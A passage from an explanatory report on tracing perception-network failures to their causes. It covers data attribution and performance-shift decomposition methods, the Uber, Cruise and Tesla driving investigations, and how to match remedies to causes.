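Some of this fragility may come from how researchers test the estimates. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the metrics and procedures behind the earlier finding. A correct estimate of the effect of removing one image out of 50,000 may look wrong, because the removal changes a network very little, while a different random start can change it a lot.

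Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, remove this source of noise by fixing the starting weights and the order of the images. They calculate each image's influence exactly by working backwards through the whole training run and adding up how the image's weight in the loss affected the final output. When random sets of 1 per cent of the images were removed from CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted outputs and those from retraining was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods.

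Explaining one output this accurately takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. If a detector takes a week to train, explaining one missed pedestrian would take three to five weeks, and 60 of them one after the other would take at least three and a half years. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that a single backward run can also explain any weighted sum of outputs. An investigator could therefore explain the total loss on all 60 failures in a cluster with one run, but would not learn which training images mattered for which failure.

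Chen and colleagues also tried to recover separate scores for 500 test images from fewer runs. The table shows the correlation with retraining for the better of their two methods, SPELL, on CIFAR-10:

| Backward runs for 500 test images | 1% of training images removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (exact calculation) | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Accuracy drops quickly with the number of runs, and even the exact calculation gets worse as more images are removed, because it extrapolates linearly from the original training set. The other method, MAGE, reproduced the exact scores far more closely than SPELL with 100 runs but predicted the results of retraining less well (a correlation of 0.34 against 0.45 with 1 per cent of images removed). The measure of closeness gives most weight to test images with large influence scores, while the correlation counts every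 test image equally.

The exact calculation also requires smooth training, in which a slight change to an image's weight in the loss has a predictable effect. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training routines aren't smooth in this sense and that adapting them can take work. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise finds that the validity of the attribution depends on the training recipe. A manufacturer that wants to use this calculation on a field failure would ideally have chosen a suitable recipe before the release and kept the random seeds.

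All these figures come from classifiers and language models. There is no comparable evidence for a detector's low pedestrian score at the place where it missed someone.

### Retraining without the suspects

A list of training images suspected of causing a failure is a hypothesis, and looking at the images is a poor way to test it. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) traces generated pictures to training images. For a picture of skateboarding, every method returned skateboarding scenes, including methods that only compare how pictures look and don't use the network. These appearance-only methods did relatively badly when the researchers removed the selected images and measured the effect.

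The decisive check is to retrain without the implicated images, and to compare the result with removing other images. Suppose attribution points to 150 images as the cause of misses in low sun. The engineers train five networks on each version of the training set and run them on 100 new low-sun scenes that played no part in the attribution:

| Training set | Average misses in 100 scenes (invented figures) |
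|---|---|
| All images | 30 |
| Without 150 random images | 30 |
| Without the 150 images that look most like the failures | 33 |
| Without the 150 implicated images | 18 |

If the five networks trained on all images miss between 27 and 33 people each, chance is unlikely to explain a count of 18. The implicated images caused part of the problem. Removing the lookalikes makes the results slightly worse, probably because the network was learning to find backlit people from some of them. If the 150 images contain unlabelled pedestrians, the engineers can correct the labels and retrain, which should work better than removing the images.

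*DATE-LM* (2025) applied this check to language models trained on data with corrupted facts. The researchers removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each subject and retrained the models. Choosing the examples by attribution led to fewer false answers than choosing them by simpler methods.

A failed check does not rule out the images as a cause. If each harmful image has a near-duplicate in the training set, removing either one changes little because the other remains. Both then get low scores, even though removing both would help. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* notes that adding up scores for single examples discards such interactions. The published correlations also come from removing random images, whereas an investigator removes a group of similar ones, for which summed scores may predict the effect less accurately.

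Attribution also can't rank images that were never taken. If the root cause is that the recording crews stopped work at three in the afternoon, engineers won't find it in any list of harmful images and have to find the gap by adding images.

### Dividing a rise in errors between two changes

When an error rate rises in service, more than one thing has often changed. Suppose a fleet's network makes the following errors:

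| | Share of driving before | Error rate before | Share of driving now | Error rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 2% | 60% | 2% |
| Night | 10% | 10% | 40% | 14% |
| Overall | | 2.8% | | 6.8% |

The overall rate has risen by 4.0 percentage points. The fleet drives more at night, and the network has become worse at night. How much of the rise comes from each change?

One way is to change the mix first. With the new mix and the old error rates, the overall rate would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 per cent, so the mix accounts for 2.4 points and the higher night error for the remaining 1.6. It is equally valid to change the night error first. With the old mix and the new error rates, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 14 = 3.2 per cent, so the night error accounts for only 0.4 points and the mix for 3.6.

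The two answers differ by 1.2 points, which arise only when both changes happen together: 30 per cent of the driving has moved to the night, where the error rate is 4 points higher than it was. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result, averages over the possible orders:

share of the mix = ½ × (2.4 + 3.6) = 3.0 points

share of the higher night error = ½ × (1.6 + 0.4) = 1.0 point

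A reasonable response to the 3.0 points is to prepare the network for more night driving, by adding night images or giving them more weight in training, or to drive less at night until that is done. For the 1.0 point, it makes sense to find out what is different about nights now, such as a new district with dim street lamps or a scratched lens, and to label recent night images.

A repair would lower the overall error rate by a different amount from either share. In today's mix, bringing the night error back to 10 per cent would lower the overall rate by 1.6 points, from 6.8 to 5.2 per cent. Bringing it down to the daytime level of 2 per cent would lower the overall rate by 4.8 points, which is more than the whole rise, because the network was weak at night before anything changed. The division explains only the rise, so that earlier weakness needs a separate explanation.

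The night figures also need to come from enough labelled images. If each figure comes from 500 images, the difference between 10 and 14 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the apparent deterioration at night could be almost entirely due to chance.

### From two numbers to whole images

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) extends the calculation to any number of changes. The investigator draws a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. Each variable has a mechanism, which is the way its values arise from the variables that point to it. The Shapley value divides the performance change among the mechanisms by averaging each one's effect over every order in which they could change, which is 120 orders for five mechanisms. The method therefore needs an estimate of the error rate for every combination of old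 and new mechanisms, most of which never occurred.

It gets these estimates by reweighting old data. In the example, night driving has gone from 10 to 40 per cent and day driving from 90 to 60 per cent, so each old night image counts as four images and each old day image as two-thirds of one. The weighted error rate is 5.2 per cent, as before. For images without such simple categories, a classifier is trained to tell old inputs from new ones. If it gives an old image an 80 per cent chance of being new, and it was trained on equal numbers of both, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

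Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They moved the model from the US Midwest to the South after removing some older patients from the Midwestern data, so part of the cause was known. The method attributed 29.5 per cent of the drop in performance to age. Collecting more data on older Midwestern patients then reduced the drop by 36.6 per cent, and worked better than retraining on all the data or on the few Southern cases available.

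Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use a different division with three terms. They compare the old and new error rates only on a shared set of inputs, those that are reasonably common in both periods. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new frequencies of an input, the shared set gives it a weight proportional to

p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

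In the day-and-night example, the shared set consists of 82 per cent day and 18 per cent night. The 4.0 points then divide as follows:

| Step | Points | What a large value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| From the old mix to the shared set, at the old error rates | 0.7 | Familiar but difficult inputs have become more common: reweight the existing training data |
| From the old to the new error rates, on the shared set | 0.7 | The relation between inputs and right answers has changed: label new data or add an input |
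| From the shared set to the new mix, at the new error rates | 2.6 | The network does badly on inputs that were rare or absent before: collect them |

This gives 3.3 points to the mix, compared with 3.0 by the Shapley value and 2.4 or 3.6 by the single orders. None of the four figures is wrong, so a report that quotes one should also name the method. Cai and colleagues describe the boundary between the two terms for the mix as somewhat arbitrary.

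They tested the suggested remedies on a model that uses census data to predict whether people have a job. When the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, the table's third term was the largest, and collecting data on all ages raised accuracy from 66 to 73 per cent. When young people were merely overrepresented, the first term grew, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69 to 80 per cent.

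### What the division assumes

The middle term can easily mislead when a relevant variable is missing. In another test, Cai and colleagues trained the model on West Virginia data that left out education, then used it in Maryland, where people are more educated. The division attributed the loss of accuracy to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland from 61 to 70 per cent, without any new training data from there. A missing variable could also explain the extra 4 points of night error. If nights have become rainier and the table has no row for rain, a change in the weather looks like a change in how the network handles darkness.

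Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the investigator knows the causal graph, has measured every variable in it, and can treat the mechanisms as able to change independently. That independence fails if, for example, the company extended its night service by sending cars to a new district with dim lamps. This decision would change both the mix of day and night driving and the error rate at night, so it makes little sense to ask what effect one change would have had without the other. The method also assumes that the old data overlap with the new. If the old data contain no snow, no weighting can show how the network would have performed in it.

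The direction of the arrows in the causal graph also matters, and it generally can't be determined from data alone. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the same loss of performance could come from a change in the inputs, if the input causes the answer, or from a change in the answers, if the answer causes the input. In a street scene, a pedestrian causes the pattern of pixels, but an annotator's label is a response to the pixels. An investigator therefore has to decide whether the "right answer" in the graph stands for the pedestrian or the label.

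*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) divides a performance gap by variable without a causal graph. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for subgroups with a large loss of performance, after an expert sets the smallest group size and the smallest loss that matter. Both methods can help an investigator decide where to look, but without causal knowledge, a variable's share of the gap doesn't show what would happen if someone changed that variable. For camera images, the useful variables are the time, the weather and the type of road, since a share for each pixel would be meaningless.

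### Applications to medical and satellite images

The simplest use of the method on images is to separate a change in the images from a change in how images relate to labels. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumour tissue in microscope images from one hospital and ran them on images from four others. Their method attributed most of the lost accuracy to the change in the images. The true cause is unknown, but the result agrees with earlier work, in which adapting a network to new images without new labels had helped.

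Dividing a loss of accuracy by cause can show how such adaptation fails. Cai and colleagues examined networks that classify land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. An ordinary network lost accuracy mainly because its internal values differed between the old and new images. A network trained to make these values indistinguishable between the two periods reduced that part of the loss. But the same values now corresponded to different classes in the two periods, and the network did no better overall.

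A visible change in the images may also be harmless. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) compared a tumour classifier's home hospital with two other sites. Every detection method flagged a large shift at both sites, but the classifier became much worse at only one. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes that a new scanner and a rise in the number of sick patients can change a network's outputs in similar ways, but a correction designed for the scanner will fail if the patients have changed. The paper's software is meant to tell these cases apart.

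Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, apply the Shapley division to networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. They had scans of 53 patients from four centres, with outlines by seven annotators. In one experiment, they trained on one annotator's outlines and tested on another's. In the other, they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth. The score, which measures how well two outlines overlap, changed as follows:

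| Average contribution to the lost overlap (percentage points, ± spread) | Annotation | Image acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| New annotator | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 1.6 ± 7.1 |
| New centre | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 6.5 ± 9.1 |

In both experiments, the method gave the larger share to the factor the researchers had deliberately changed. A new annotator changes the standard against which the network's outlines are compared, so that share doesn't mean the outlines have got worse. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest standardising the annotation in that case, and making the scanners' images more alike when the centre is new.

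The spread is larger than the average in every cell, so the averages are poor estimates for any single hospital. The smaller shares may also be real, because different annotators may have labelled different patients. Gordaliza and colleagues can't tell how accurate the division is, because nobody knows the true shares. They propose testing it next on synthetic images with planted changes.

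## What did investigations of real failures find?

Usually only the company has the recordings and software needed for the experiments described so far, so outside investigators depend on what it gives them. The three American cases below all involve automated or assisted driving, but investigators had very different amounts of evidence in each.

### Uber in Tempe: an object without a past

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on an unusually complete record. Uber supplied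 a playback of the sensor data, the software's labels and predicted paths for the woman, its planned actions, and video of the employee. Volvo's own recorders in the car confirmed the speeds.

The software itself had noticed nothing wrong, and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

The software detected each object, classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and then predicted its path. The prediction combined the object's earlier positions with a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, that goal was usually to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their measured speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

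Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored its earlier positions and treated it as new. This is how it dealt with the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
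| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software could not calculate speed from a single position, so after a change of label it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the label then stayed the same, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Neither prediction showed her walking into the car's path. A person walking at an ordinary pace of 1.4 m/s would have moved 3.6 metres between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it could have measured that movement even with the wrong label.

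The NTSB links the misclassification to the missing crosswalk, but does not trace it to training images or anything else inside the classifier. It treats such mistakes as a limitation Uber should have expected. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained its operators for such encounters, but its software could not assign the goal of crossing the road to people outside crosswalks.

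### How much did the delayed braking matter?

The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, for any emergency that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or building up the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert her.

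After the pause, the software would brake to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The figures in the report suggest that removing the pause alone would have achieved little. The car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Because the system limited how quickly braking could build up, an immediate response would have cut the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. Uber later removed the pause and raised the limit to 20 m/s³. With both changes, the same calculation gives an impact speed of a little over 20 mph.

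The car would have had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact to stop completely within its original limits. At that moment, the software classified the woman as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. The path prediction therefore mattered more than the pause, although braking without the pause might still have lowered the impact speed enough to save her life.

Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have been a backup, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors would work ideally, so the result is probably optimistic. However, when Thatcham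 Research, a British test centre, repeated the scene on a track with a dummy, the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

### The operator and the company

The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down towards it, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

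The dashcam video alone could not support this conclusion, because the woman becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see much more easily than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer driving at 5 mph spotted a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The officer knew that somebody would be there, so the test shows that the woman was visible but not how soon an ordinary driver would have noticed her.

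The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the woman's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The order of that list matters less for prevention than it may seem. NTSB notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it fails less often. Replacing the distracted operator would not have removed that weakness. Uber had made the job harder in autumn 2017 by cutting the crew from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and NTSB found no sign that anybody had reviewed this operator's before the crash. The division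 had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed nearly every part of this chain. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Cars carried two people again, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also created a safety department and limited its tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

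Uber then ran the Tempe scene through a simulator with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence that the new version handles this scene. It doesn't show which change was needed, because Uber changed several things together. Developers who know the scene can also tune their software to it.

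### Cruise in San Francisco: a collision misread

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it moved to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

Two reviews followed, both commissioned by Cruise or its owner. The engineering firm Exponent looked for the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told the authorities. Cruise (2024) published both in a filing with California's utilities regulator, with many redactions in the engineering review. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

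Exponent found that the taxi's perception system accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the other car hit her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, summarises three mistakes the system then made: it failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of the taxi had hit her, and got the taxi's position wrong. Because of these mistakes, the taxi kept driving instead of making an emergency stop.

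According to an explanation that Cruise's director of systems integrity prepared for regulators, Remote Assistance, the company's remote support centre, had recorded a "minor collision", and the taxi was programmed to respond to one by pulling over. Cruise's cars would search up to 100 feet or a full block for a safe place to stop. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly said it was good that the taxi had stopped after 20 feet, when it detected interference with a tyre, according to Quinn Emanuel.

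Pulling over is sensible after a scraped bumper, since a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another crash. The logic did what its designers intended, but it acted on a false description of the event. It is fair to blame the logic for depending on a correct one. The car had been tracking a person immediately before the impact, and a rule that it must stay still after any contact until it had located that person would have prevented the dragging, despite all three mistakes.

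Human supervision could not make up for this. Nobody was in the driver's seat, and according to notes from Cruise's internal review, one remote operator saw the car "already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not interview that operator.

### What Cruise knew and what it disclosed

Cruise's recording system worked, but its staff took hours to discover the most important fact, that the taxi had dragged a woman. The taxi sent a short video within minutes, which showed another car hitting her but ended before the dragging. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, and the pictures were in the company's incident database by 2:23 a.m. A 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed everything, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody knew because the system sent a notification only at 6:28 a.m., after it had processed all the other data from the car.

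The director of systems integrity had already told colleagues at 3:45 a.m., just over six hours after the collision, that movement data from Remote Assistance suggested the car had travelled one or two car lengths with the woman underneath.

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. NHTSA had asked in advance how the car had behaved after the impact, and whether the car or a remote assistant could have told that someone was trapped. In its preparatory meeting, the Cruise team called the movement the "biggest issue" but planned to play the full video and wait for questions. The connection kept failing while the video played, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

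NHTSA received the video within hours. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says it learned of the dragging only from another agency, and that this impeded its oversight. Cruise kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, even after senior staff knew this was false.

Quinn Emanuel attributed the omissions to poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and found no proof that Cruise deliberately tried to mislead them. The law firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed 88 current or former Cruise staff and contractors but no regulators. It also could not establish for certain which video Cruise showed the Department of Motor Vehicles.

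The recordings survived, so a technical analysis was still possible despite the incomplete disclosure. The main harm was probably delay. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve the cars' ability to detect people underneath them or just beyond their immediate surroundings. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the evidence did not justify grounding the fleet, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". California did not suspend the driverless permits until 24 October. If officials had understood on the first day that a car might drive off with a person beneath it, they could have suspended the permits three weeks earlier.

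After the suspension, Cruise stopped operations nationwide and later carried out a safety recall. Vogt resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

### Tesla: when the warning system fails

Tesla's case differs from the other two because it concerns a pattern of crashes and a driver who is supposed to be in charge. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that requires constant supervision. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering about 2.4 million vehicles after four crashes in which FSD was on and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA learned of the crashes through the federal crash-reporting order, according to its *FSD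 Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

Tesla began removing radar from its cars' perception in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. Because cameras work poorly in glare or fog, Tesla added a degradation detector, which should recognise when their view has deteriorated and warn the driver. This detector is a runtime monitor. It only needs to determine whether the cameras could detect a car ahead, not whether one is there.

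On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) raises the concern that the detector missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

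At 110 km/h, a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 128 metres to stop. To avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, the driver therefore needs a warning at least about four seconds before the car would reach it.

NHTSA narrowed its description of the problem during the inquiry. In 2024 it described a failure of FSD's controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility, and in 2026 a failure of the detector to recognise the condition and warn the driver. The narrower question is easier to answer, but it leaves out the missed vehicles. A perfect detector would contain the perception failure by handing the driving to a person in time, but not fix it, because the cameras would still be unable to see through the glare.

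### Three crashes out of nine

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and started developing an update to the detector the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it.

"Might have affected" is a weak claim, since an earlier warning affects a crash even if the driver still can't avoid it. The update would apparently not have changed the other six crashes, so the detector may have other weaknesses or some of the crashes may have other causes. Nine crashes are also too few to show much about similar crashes in general. Even if they were a random sample, the true share that the update might have affected could be anywhere from about 7 to 70 per cent. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars.

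The figure of nine is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. A search for crashes in glare or fog will miss recordings that nobody labelled with those conditions.

Tesla's public statements have been much more confident. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said that direct photon counting, which it called a breakthrough, eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Elon Musk has written that FSD "can operate in all conditions", but Tesla's website has a footnote requiring active supervision.

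### What NHTSA still wants to know

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA had made no defect finding when it sent the letter, which refers to an "alleged defect".

Many of the requests relate to problems described in earlier sections. NHTSA asks for the mileage driven each month with FSD and in other modes, which would supply the missing denominator. It also asks for the detector's rates of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, the threshold Tesla set, and the number of training and test images that showed fog, glare or dust. For each crash, it asks which software was running, whether the update was installed, and how long before impact the last warning came.

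Tesla must also state how long the detector takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then waits before warning the driver, and when the system switches itself off. NHTSA also asks how far away the cameras can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The answers would help show whether the detector reacts too slowly or the cameras' view of the road disappears too suddenly for any warning to help.

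NHTSA also asks Tesla about every public update since April 2023 that was meant to prevent unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including any effect on missed detections. It separately asks about a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which could lead drivers to miss the alert even if the detector worked.

One request is for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Showing that would require comparing what each type of sensor could have detected in each crash.

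### Where in the chain did the causes lie?

| | Uber | Cruise | Tesla (under investigation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Changing labels, never "pedestrian" | Lost the woman's position and misjudged the impact | Lost or never detected vehicles ahead in some crashes |
| Logic after perception | Discarded earlier positions, delayed braking | Pulled over after a "minor" collision | Warned late or not at all |
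| Human supervision | Operator watching her phone | Nobody in the driver's seat | Driver possibly unaware of the need to act |
| Organisation | Few safeguards, little checking of operators | Incomplete disclosure, fleet kept running | Crash data hard to search |

Perception went wrong in both completed cases. The published findings establish what the software got wrong and what followed, but they do not trace either failure to training images, labels or anything else inside a network. By the standard of the previous sections, each failure has been localised only to a component. In the Tesla case, NHTSA has requested counts of training images with fog or glare, which could help show whether the training data contributed.

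In the Uber and Cruise cases, harm was probably easiest to prevent in the logic that runs after perception. Uber could have kept an object's earlier positions without improving its classifier, and Cruise could have barred its cars from moving after hitting a person. Such changes also protect against undiscovered perception failures. But a car that keeps old positions may attach them to the wrong object, and one that stays stopped after a harmless bump may block an ambulance.

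Human supervision is harder to assess because each company used it differently. Uber relied on a person to notice danger without an alert. Tesla's drivers must also watch the road, but NHTSA suspects they may not have known the system had reached its limits. In both cases, people have less reason to watch closely when the system usually works well, so they are less likely to catch a rare failure.

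The organisation's influence is clearest at Uber, where management had chosen the crew size, switched off the backup and left the camera recordings mostly unwatched. The evidence at Cruise is about conduct after the crash, so it can explain why regulators learned of the dragging late but not why the car misread the collision. Quinn Emanuel expressly left it to engineers to assess the safety of the cars and the company's safety processes.

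### What three cases cannot show about frequency

These cases are well documented because people were badly hurt or because a regulator saw a pattern. They are not a random sample, so they can't show how often perception networks fail or what share of failures begins in perception rather than in later logic.

Crash investigations also make safeguards seem to fail more often than they do. Suppose a fleet's software fails to detect 1,000 pedestrians on a collision course, and its operators are looking away 5 per cent of the time. If an attentive operator always brakes in time, there will be 50 collisions. Investigators will find a distracted operator in every one of them, and may conclude that operators are nearly always distracted. The other 950 failures have the same cause in the software, but nobody investigates them unless the company records and reviews each takeover.

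Uber's earlier crashes would have given little warning of the Tempe crash, in which a test car hit a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car. Counting crashes would therefore have drawn attention to rear-end collisions.

Cruise's collision was its first to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. If such injuries happen at a constant rate, a first one after five million miles is compatible with a rate anywhere from one in 1.4 million miles to one in about 200 million. This exact sequence may have been extremely rare, as Vogt said. But the car's inability to tell whether someone is underneath it could also matter after a fall at the kerb or a low-speed bump in a car park, and one such injury in five million miles is very weak evidence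 of how often that would happen.

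## Why must the cause be known before a remedy is chosen?

After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software, backup braking, crew and test route all at once. A company can do that with a small test fleet, but one with thousands of robotaxis in service usually has to choose what to change. The words "pedestrian missed" on a failure report are no basis for that choice because they don't identify the cause.

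Different causes can produce the same wrong output, and each remedy addresses only some causes. Engineers who know only the wrong output therefore can't tell which remedy will work.

A team needs to know enough about the cause to choose between the remedies it has. If a network misses people in grey coats in low sun, the training set may have had too few backlit people or too few grey coats. New images of people in grey coats in low sun would address both, so the team doesn't need to find out which it was. But if the tracker might be dropping correct detections, the team has to check, because new training images won't fix the tracker. If accidents have no single root cause, as critics of root-cause analysis argue, diagnosis is more important, because several causes may need several remedies.

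### Which remedy acts on which cause

| Cause | Remedy that acts on it | What can remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training images of a condition | Collect and label more of them, then retrain | Inconsistent labels, mistakes in later steps |
| Wrong or inconsistent labels | Write a clearer labelling rule, relabel and retrain | Gaps in the training set |
| The sensor data do not contain the answer | Add another sensor or change the exposure | Later steps that discard the new detections |
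| A later step drops or misuses correct outputs | Change the logic of that step | The detector's own misses |
| The cars run a different build or the wrong settings | Correct the deployment | Weaknesses that both builds share |
| A person gives a wrong answer or misses an alert | Change the procedure, the display or the staffing | Whatever made the car depend on that person |
| No affordable change makes the system reliable in some condition | Remove that condition from the operational design domain | The same weakness wherever the cars still drive |

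Some remedies, such as changing a filter, may take days, while others, such as fitting a new sensor to a whole fleet, may take years. Teams tend to favor the remedy they know best, so a group that trains networks will probably suggest retraining.

### A hundred missed pedestrians

In an invented case, a fleet has missed 100 pedestrians. The failure reports all look alike, with a person in the recording and nobody on the final object list, but a team has traced each miss to its cause:

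- In 60 cases, the detector missed someone in low sun because the training set had few such images.
- In 25 cases, a parked car hid most of the person. Annotators had labelled such people inconsistently, so the detector's scores for them fell just below the threshold.
- In 15 cases, the detector found the person, but the tracker dropped the detection. It passes on only objects that appear in five images in a row, and a lamp post had interrupted the series.

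| Remedy | Low-sun misses removed | Label misses removed | Tracker misses removed | Misses left at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More low-sun images | up to 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Relabelling under a clear rule | 0 | up to 25 | 0 | 75 |
| A corrected tracker rule | 0 | 0 | up to 15 | 85 |
| A lidar that feeds the same tracker | up to 60 | up to 25 | 0 | 15 |

Real remedies seldom reach these limits. If the new images remove 80 per cent of the low-sun misses, the total falls from 100 to 52. A team that hadn't separated the causes would think the remedy was half finished and might order more low-sun images, which could remove at most 12 more misses and would leave the other 40. If annotators labelled the new images under the old, inconsistent rule, the label problem might get worse.

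The table also assumes that each miss has one cause. Suppose the tracker would have dropped 20 of the 60 people in low sun even if the detector had found them. Perfect retraining then removes only 40 misses, because the other 20 become tracker misses. Correcting the tracker removes 15 misses before retraining but 35 after it. An engineer who tried the tracker correction first could easily reject it as not worth the trouble.

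Banning the cars from driving in low sun would immediately prevent all 60 low-sun misses, along with any of the other 40 that happened in low sun. But it would not fix any of the causes, so the misses would resume if the cars were allowed to drive in low sun again.

### Waymo and the school buses

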